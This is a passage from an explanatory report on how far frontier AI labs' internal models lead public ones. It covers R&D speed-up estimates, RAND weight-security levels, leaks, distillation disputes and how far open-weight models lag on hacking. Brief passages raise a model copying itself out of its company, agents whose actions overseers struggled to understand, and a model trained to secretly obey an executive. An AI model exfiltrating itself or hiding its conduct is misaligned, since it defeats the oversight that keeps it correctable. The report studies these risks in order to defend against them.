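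Mathematicians do not yet understand the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis well. Alpöge published no written version because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein's unfinished guide is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it awards its $1 million prize for a solution.

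The proof is weaker evidence about the internal lead than about mathematics. The International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* observed that Alpöge did not specify which version of Claude he used in his announcement, so the claim that it was an unreleased research version depends on Mills's account. An expert also steered the work, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He may also have had far more computing power than any customer would pay for. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary users, and can therefore do much more even with the same model.

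To find out how much of the result came from the model and how much from the budget, someone would have to give a public model the same problem, guidance and computing power. Nobody has published such a test, and it is now too late for a clean one on the Riemann hypothesis, because future models may learn the proof from the internet.

### Whether internal use widens the lead

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

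Claude's share of the work is not enough to work out how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, work that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because work that Claude leads still takes time and people have to check it.

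In a public report on the risks of its models in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The unpublished version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

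METR's later finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before does not necessarily contradict the company, which was describing only the effect of AI. METR's figure covers every cause, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. METR would not have been surprised by a total of 1.3 or 3, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company is above or below 2.

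Employees' impressions are much more dramatic. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR called these informal polls very weak evidence. Staff answered quickly, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

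Outsiders can't resolve the matter from METR's evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

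OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its pretraining scores in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, The Free Press Journal reports. METR, by contrast, was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's recent progress. This may reflect a real difference between the companies or a difference in what was measured, since OpenAI was describing only pretraining.

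Faster research widens the lead of unreleased models over public ones, even if the company releases its models as promptly as before. At Anthropic's old rate of 13.6 points a year, a model held back for two months is about 2.3 points ahead. At 1.9 times that rate, it is about 4.3 points ahead.

The wait for public release could also grow. Buck and Anders expect that a company whose AI has put it solidly ahead would feel less pressure to release anything and could keep its best models for research. They thought competition had shortened leads, so by the same reasoning, weaker competition would lengthen them. Competition hasn't obviously weakened, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both improving quickly in 2026 and each still has to worry that the other will release first. Safety concerns currently seem more likely than a comfortable lead over rivals to cause long delays.

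### Developers with no public model

All of these estimates compare an internal model with something the same company has released or tested in the open. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the US government therefore has no visibility into it. Its best model could be a year behind the public ones or ahead of them all. The same is true of any model that a state has trained in secret. We can't infer the lead in either case from an average calculated from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would be a mistake to count it as zero.

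A developer's computing power limits what it could have trained, but only loosely, because a better method can make up for fewer chips.

### What would settle it

An outside evaluator could test a company's best internal model and the best public model from any company on the same day, with the same tasks and spending limit. The comparison has to include rivals' public models because a company six months ahead of its own products may be only a month ahead of someone else's. It should cover hacking, biology and AI research separately because the lead can differ widely between subjects, as it did for Mythos Preview. The company would also have to include models it has no plans to sell, such as Model 2. METR's work at Anthropic came closest to this, but it covered only one company and aimed to measure acceleration.

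Researchers could also measure past leads exactly if companies kept dated records. Anthropic could give an evaluator Model 2's scores from July 2026, and the evaluator could note the month when a public model first matched them. This would come too late to warn anyone about Model 2, but a dozen such cases from several companies would show whether the lead is growing. If public models usually catch up within two or three months, the America First Policy Institute's estimate is about right, and the employees who spoke to Axios were probably describing a brief advantage. If the wait has grown to six months or more since Mythos Preview, competition no longer keeps the lead short.

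## Theft, insiders and accidental leaks

A company that is six months ahead can lose its lead if a hacker steals its work, an employee carries it out, or staff publish it by mistake. The damage depends on what gets out. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model. Anyone who learns how the company trained it can build similar models, given enough chips. A rival who learns only that the model exists still knows that such a model can be built.

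### What a thief can do with it

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen copy. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, so a million words would cost the thief less than $7. The thief would also need to know how the network is arranged, but might be able to work that out from the weights. These prices are out of date, but running a model is still much cheaper than training one. Running a stolen model on a large scale still takes a data centre, which a state may already have.

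Technical recipes are the methods and know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a thief can use a recipe in every model they build afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. If efficiency improves about threefold a year, as mentioned earlier, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about nine times as much computation as the leader, and stolen recipes could remove most of that handicap.

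To use most stolen recipes, a thief still needs chips, data and good engineers, or a buyer who has them. Many methods that developers apply after the main stage of training are exceptions because they need few resources. A small group could use a stolen method of this kind to strengthen an open-weight model.

Recipes are also much easier to take than weights. Some of the most important ideas in AI fit into a few sentences, and experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

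Competitors often learn that something is possible without stealing anything. When OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, its competitors could see that this approach worked and put their own money into it.

Someone can also steal access to a model, for example by using another person's password. The model runs on its owner's computers, so the thief needs no chips of their own, but the owner can cut off their access.

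### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights. It then defined five security levels by the kind of attack that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
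| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights if an employee takes a bribe or somebody forgets about a second copy. Eight of the 38 routes are probably closed to criminals but open to states, so keeping criminals out for years is little evidence that a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

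RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also thought that nobody could use the products then on sale to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A model that serves customers online needs some connection to the internet, so strict security gives a company another reason to keep its best model for its own staff, which is what critics of secret development fear.

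The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

### Where developers stood in 2026

In 2025, Google described the security of Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with RAND SL2", according to AI Frontiers. Level 2 does not cover insiders or organised criminals. Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for its strongest models in May 2025, which aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it gave level 5 security as an example of a safeguard that one company might be unable to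 achieve alone, and quoted RAND's judgment on it.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and a list of measures does not show whether an attacker could get past them. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have many of the basic protections for their recipes, but not the much more disruptive protections needed against state attackers.

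A plan to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029 is the clearest sign that no developer had reached it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of the plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March for a non-profit task force, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to, which requires them to start work on the buildings and chips years earlier.

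Under the draft, a company would keep its strongest models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in a separate part of that network, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than three years, but copying a ten-page description of a training method, at about 30 kilobytes, would take three seconds. The limit therefore protects weights very well but does very little to protect training methods. It may also prevent a company from training one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange so much data.

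Current chips are another obstacle. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer around them for some of their protection, and manufacturers don't design their security features to withstand physical attack. New features take years to develop, so a company that requests them only after discovering a dangerous capability will get them too late.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that ordinary monitoring also needs improvement. OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand what their agents were doing, and a professional spy would try to be much harder to notice. In *Autonomous Threat*, a Berkeley professor told Conger that OpenAI did not seem to have built an adequate test environment. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, but they have not yet written measures specifically for it.

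### What has escaped so far

RAND counted one case, "arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited the leaks from Meta and Mistral. AI Frontiers describes the incidents at OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. The table adds three later or better-documented cases.

| Date | What escaped | Route | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to 2023 | Google's files on its AI chips and the software that runs them | Linwei Ding, an engineer, copied them to a personal account | A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026 |
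| Early 2023 | OpenAI staff's discussions of how they designed models | A hacker got into an internal forum | OpenAI told its staff in April 2023; the public found out in July 2024 |
| March 2023 | Weights of Meta's LLaMA | Somebody posted them online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers | Meta could not recall the copies |
| January 2024 | Weights of an older Mistral model | An employee of a customer with early access posted them | Mistral confirmed the leak; the copies stayed in circulation |
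| January 2025 | Access to DeepSeek's databases | Security researchers found a way in | DeepSeek closed it |
| July 2025 | Access to at least 52 internal xAI models | A US government employee accidentally published a key | Outsiders could have used unreleased models |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's draft documents about Mythos | Anthropic left them where the public could reach them | The public heard of the model before its announcement on 7 April |
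| April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | A small group reportedly got in through a contractor's systems | Anthropic investigated; it said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected |

Both sets of weights leaked after the developer had given copies to outsiders. This supports keeping the weights in-house and letting partners use the model remotely, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the April 2026 case shows that unauthorized people can still gain access through a partner or contractor. The Mythos documents revealed much less than the weights would have. Rivals and foreign governments could learn from them that Anthropic had an unusually capable model, but not how to build one.

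Most of these cases involved simple mistakes or people who already had access. That pattern may reflect which leaks become public as much as which ones happen, because spies try to hide their thefts and anyone who posts weights on the internet reveals the leak.

By December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that a state or criminal group had stolen a closed frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A state can run the copy in its own data centres without telling anyone. The victim may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the forum breach. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

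The lack of news about a theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. If someone thought there was a 30% chance that a theft had happened, and that the public would have heard about 20% of such thefts by now, the lack of news should lower their estimate only to about 26% (0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7)). Detection can also be slow. Ding began copying files in May 2022, and Google did not discover it until around the end of 2023.

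### Fewer leaks, fewer witnesses

The main defence for recipes is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that each person knows only the part they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues begin at level 2 with an informal rule that staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, and level 4 separates them with encryption, so a spy who gets a job at the company can steal from only one. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel bans or have to live on site.

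These rules also reduce the number of people who could notice and report misconduct. For illustration, assume that each person who knows about a project has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a given year, and that each would have a 5% chance of reporting serious misconduct there:

| People who know | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance that someone reports misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | Almost 100% |
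| 20 | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |

Cutting the group from 200 people to 20 prevents most leaks and still leaves a fair chance that someone will report misconduct. A further cut to 5 prevents few additional leaks but makes a report much less likely. The real numbers are unknown, and people who work closely together will influence one another. Dividing the work into compartments also makes misconduct harder to recognise. An engineer who sees only one part of a training run may be unable to tell that the finished model will secretly obey the chief executive.

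Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, but their higher levels also include close monitoring of staff, confidentiality agreements for each compartment and false information planted to identify leakers. Software that detects an employee copying confidential files cannot easily distinguish files meant for a competitor from files meant for a regulator. Legal protection for whistleblowers (see the section on disclosure) may not help someone who cannot get the evidence out.

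After the forum breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information. He said his warning about security had contributed to the dismissal, which OpenAI denied. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because they could not see the material.

Some security measures help with both problems. If two people must approve any access to the weights, a thief needs an accomplice, and so does an executive who wants to use the model for a private purpose. Tamper-proof records of access also help with both. A company could also let an independent inspector into every compartment, on condition that the inspector shares only conclusions outside the company. That would preserve oversight better than relying on a few isolated employees, but it would break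 the level 5 rule against working across compartments and make the inspector a valuable target for foreign spies to recruit.

### Screening foreign staff

Some people want AI companies to screen foreign employees more strictly or keep them away from the most sensitive work, and some evidence supports them. Prosecutors showed that Ding, a Chinese citizen, had been working with Chinese technology companies while he was employed at Google. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that recruiting, pressuring or planting employees worried them most. A government can pressure even an entirely loyal employee by threatening relatives who live within its reach. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their vetting of staff.

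One objection to excluding researchers from China is that it would slow the companies down and might send some of those researchers to Chinese competitors. The think tank MacroPolo found that people with first degrees from China made up 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with American first degrees. American law also generally forbids employers to reject people for their national origin, with exceptions for some national security work.

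The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, shows the risk of false accusations. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that courts had convicted only about a quarter of all defendants. Researchers who expect to be suspected because of their background may leave or hesitate to report a foreign contact that the security team needs to know about.

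Citizenship is also a poor guide to who will leak. Edward Snowden, who took a huge number of secret files from the NSA, was an American with a top-level clearance. In the table of cases above, screening by nationality would clearly have been relevant only to Ding. Supporters of such screening can fairly answer that the table leaves out successful spies, but that doesn't show what share of those spies are foreign citizens.

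The evidence better supports screening people according to what they can access. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting for staff of any nationality. Everyone would complete a detailed background form, and people with more access would face interviews, closer monitoring and a duty to report foreign contacts. However, a private company cannot search intelligence files. Their draft does not settle whether companies can vet people well enough without the government, and AI Frontiers suggests that key staff may need official security clearances.

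The export controls of June 2026 covered all of Anthropic's foreign staff, so they were a brief, accidental trial of a much less selective rule. The government has published no evidence that any of these employees was a security risk.

### Testing the defences against a state

A company could put a marked dummy file where it normally keeps its weights and invite government specialists to steal it. The team would have 100 people, a year and $10 million, matching RAND's description of level 4. The company's ordinary security staff would not know when the attempt was under way.

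One failed attempt would be weak evidence of good security, because even if each operation had a 10% chance of success, five in a row would all fail 59% of the time (0.9^5). Leading states can run more than 100 operations of this size a year, according to RAND. If ten of them targeted the same company, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance per operation is below 10%, the company would have to withstand 29 independent attempts, which would cost $290 million at $10 million each.

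Testing the layers of defence separately would be cheaper. For example, testers could start with a cooperating employee's password and see whether the remaining defences stop them. An independent body could then publish how many attempts it made and how far each one got, without describing the methods.

Even passing every one of these tests would not prove level 5 security, where the attacker may spend a hundred times as much. The best evidence for level 5 would come from intelligence agencies with sources inside foreign services, because the agencies could find out whether those services had tried and failed to steal the weights. The agencies would probably classify what they learned. A security failure would be easier to prove, because finding one marked file on a foreign state's computers would be enough.

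## Copying from model outputs and catching up independently

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, without breaking into the company that owns it. This practice, called distillation, became a major source of dispute between American and Chinese AI companies in 2026. Competitors can also develop the same abilities through their own research, which security at the leading company cannot prevent.

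### How distillation works

Suppose a small company has a weak model that gets timetable questions wrong. If a user asks when a train arrives that leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, the model adds the figures as if they were decimals and answers 10:25. The company could improve it in four steps:

1. It writes 10,000 questions about times, distances and prices.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers, including the working. For the train, the stronger model writes that 60 minutes takes it to 10:40 and the other 25 to 11:05.
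3. It throws out answers that are wrong or badly explained.
4. It trains the weak model to predict the saved answers word by word.

Afterwards the weak model tends to work through new questions in the same way. The company never needs to see the stronger model's weights.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and made 10,750 bilingual training examples. The details come from a Reuters investigation relayed in GSMinfo's *Китайские модели искусственного интеллекта обучаются на ответах ChatGPT*.

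The stronger model can also grade the weak model's answers, and training then rewards the answers that earn high grades.

### What a weaker model can learn this way

The Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller Qwen models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compares their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Size here means the number of weights a model uses for each fragment of text.

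| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. Distillation therefore seems to work well for narrow skills with a recognisable method, and less well for subjects that need a lot of knowledge. OpenAI's small "mini" models are also weak at recalling facts.

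Long tasks are also hard to teach from examples alone. A model repairing a large program over several hours will make mistakes that never appeared in the stronger model's answers, and it has to learn to recover from them. Developers usually teach this through a lot of trial and error, which requires computing power of their own.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. The evidence for this is thin. One of Epoch AI's main examples, the open model Olmo 3, beat similar models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of the method.

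The stronger model's safeguards may not transfer. A company that collects answers doesn't get the separate filters that screen requests, and it can leave refusals out of the training data. Anthropic argues that dangerous abilities could therefore spread without the original protections.

### Why unreleased models are harder to copy

Distillation requires many answers from a model, so a rival can't distill a model it can't access. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could make it hard for others to keep up by reserving their best models for themselves or selected customers. Filters on a public model can protect a single ability in the same way. Someone collecting Fable 5's answers would have learned little about its hacking ability, because an older model answered the hacking requests.

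This protection has gaps. Partners with access to a restricted model could save its answers, and a company may publish some of the model's work itself, as OpenAI did with its 722 mathematics manuscripts. Abilities can also pass through a second model. Anthropic used its unreleased Model 2 to generate data. If a company trains a public model on such data, its customers can distil some of the unreleased model's abilities from the public one. It is unknown how much of those abilities would survive two rounds of copying.

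### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models, according to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, partly from technical records that matched particular staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

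Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. Freifeld (2026) reported the accusation in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, citing a letter seen by Reuters.

The US government made its own accusation in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

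The agencies also claimed that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and was offline for much of that month because of the export controls, and Kimi K3 followed in July. If the agencies are right, a rival trained on data from a new public model within weeks of its release.

Some details in the advisory are wrong or badly worded. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates that model to 29 September 2025. The advisory also says DeepSeek used the listed models to train R1 and V3, but every Claude model on the list came out after the original R1, which was released in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. These problems are a reason to want the underlying evidence, though they don't refute the accusation.

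### China's reply and the charge of inconsistency

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, in its *Nature* paper on R1. It denied deliberately training the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but said web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

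Distillation is not illegal in itself, although Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover it. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale copying that amounted to theft.

Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a company uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice ends. Critics also find it inconsistent for American developers to complain about distillation, since they trained their own models on books and websites without asking the authors. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models,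 as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

That last comparison is weak, because Chinese developers publish those models for others to build on, while Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The comparison with books is harder to dismiss. But neither comparison affects how far a capability spreads, since a distilled model works equally well whether or not its developer had permission.

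### How much the copying explains

Judging by Anthropic's numbers, copying from Claude seems to have contributed much less to DeepSeek's capabilities than to MiniMax's. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, and that distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of similar length, it would have collected about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what distilling R1 takes. This estimate is rough, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek also copied models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

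Chinese companies have made their own advances. DeepSeek developed and published methods that reduce the cost of training and running models. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, which invests in the industry, credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers and strong models of their own. In its view, distillation mainly helps with the expensive last step from a strong model to one near the frontier.

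Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate copying from independent progress. *GLM-5.3*, the company's page for the model, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. The model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai said the hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. The American agencies allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Measuring how much those tokens contributed would require training the same base model with and without them, and only Z.ai has the data to do that.

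Anthropic has a commercial interest in how much of China's AI progress people attribute to copying from American models. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues that Chinese progress looks like proof that the limits don't work if people overlook the copying. That argument is stronger if most of the progress came from American models.

### Catching up without copying

Researchers publish many of their methods, and competitors can sometimes work out the unpublished ones. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less computation.

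People also take their knowledge to new jobs. For example, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work for OpenAI. An employee who remembers that a certain approach failed can save a new employer months of experiments without stealing any files. These moves help the leading companies as well as those that are behind, because the leaders pay more and hire away researchers too.

Competitors who know the method still need time to catch up. A new training run might take three months, and the leader keeps improving meanwhile. Competitors also have to find out which details matter. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still used much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that borrowed ideas had not replaced their own research.

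Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as those two companies combined. Algorithmic progress gradually makes up for such a difference. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the rate used earlier, a developer with a tenth of the computing power could match a fixed level of ability after 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). If distillation also cut the computation needed to a quarter, efficiency would have to improve only 2.5-fold, which would take about ten months.

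The measured lags are shorter than ten months, perhaps because efficiency is improving more than threefold a year, or because the weaker developers are learning more from published and leaked methods than this calculation assumes. Test results may also overstate how capable their models are.

Better methods also make models cheaper to run. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less before. This puts abilities within reach of people without a data centre, although a small model that matches the earlier models' average score can still be worse at a particular dangerous task.

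### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are a useful measure of how quickly abilities spread to everyone, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to estimate how far they lagged behind the best closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measured the lag from the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months.

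This test favors open models. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of the samples. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag becomes six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier.

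The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short computer security tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from four months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such networks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

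The American testing centre CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, and found it similar to GPT-5.2 in general ability and to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. The table's lags for this comparison are based on the models' release dates.

| Measurement | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
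| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, while AISI's range for hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking is near the top of AISI's new range, but the two organizations use different tests.

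Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's four-month gap could be nearly eight months. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

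A lag of four months also means only that an open model has just matched an older closed model, not that one will match today's best closed model in four months. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Once an open model catches up, using it can be very cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

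### Developers that have begun to hold back weights

All these measurements depend on developers publishing their weights, and several became more reluctant to do so in 2026. Meta had been the best-known American supporter of open models, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April, as available only through the company's own service. Shortly before that release, Meta reportedly planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

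In August Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time for safety tests with selected security partners and then released the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of any language model that officials consider "world-leading". Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models before release. Alibaba went further and released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities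 amid proposed export ban*.

DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its weights in December, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported. The company will assess each model for its potential to help with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and mass manipulation, and for the risk of losing control of it. Inc. Russia describes three levels:

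- If a model is weaker than the best open models in an area, DeepSeek can publish it after routine checks.
- If it equals or beats the best open models but not the best closed ones, it also needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- If it equals or beats the best closed models in any of the dangerous areas, DeepSeek must show an adequate safety margin before publishing the weights. Otherwise it can delay the release, limit some of the model's abilities or substitute another version.

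The policy doesn't yet keep any particular model closed. Its levels depend on what other companies have released, not on a fixed amount of danger. If American companies release models that are better at hacking, DeepSeek can publish a stronger one without reaching the highest level. The policy could stop DeepSeek from publishing a model as good as the best closed ones, but it would do little to stop a dangerous ability from becoming public several months later.

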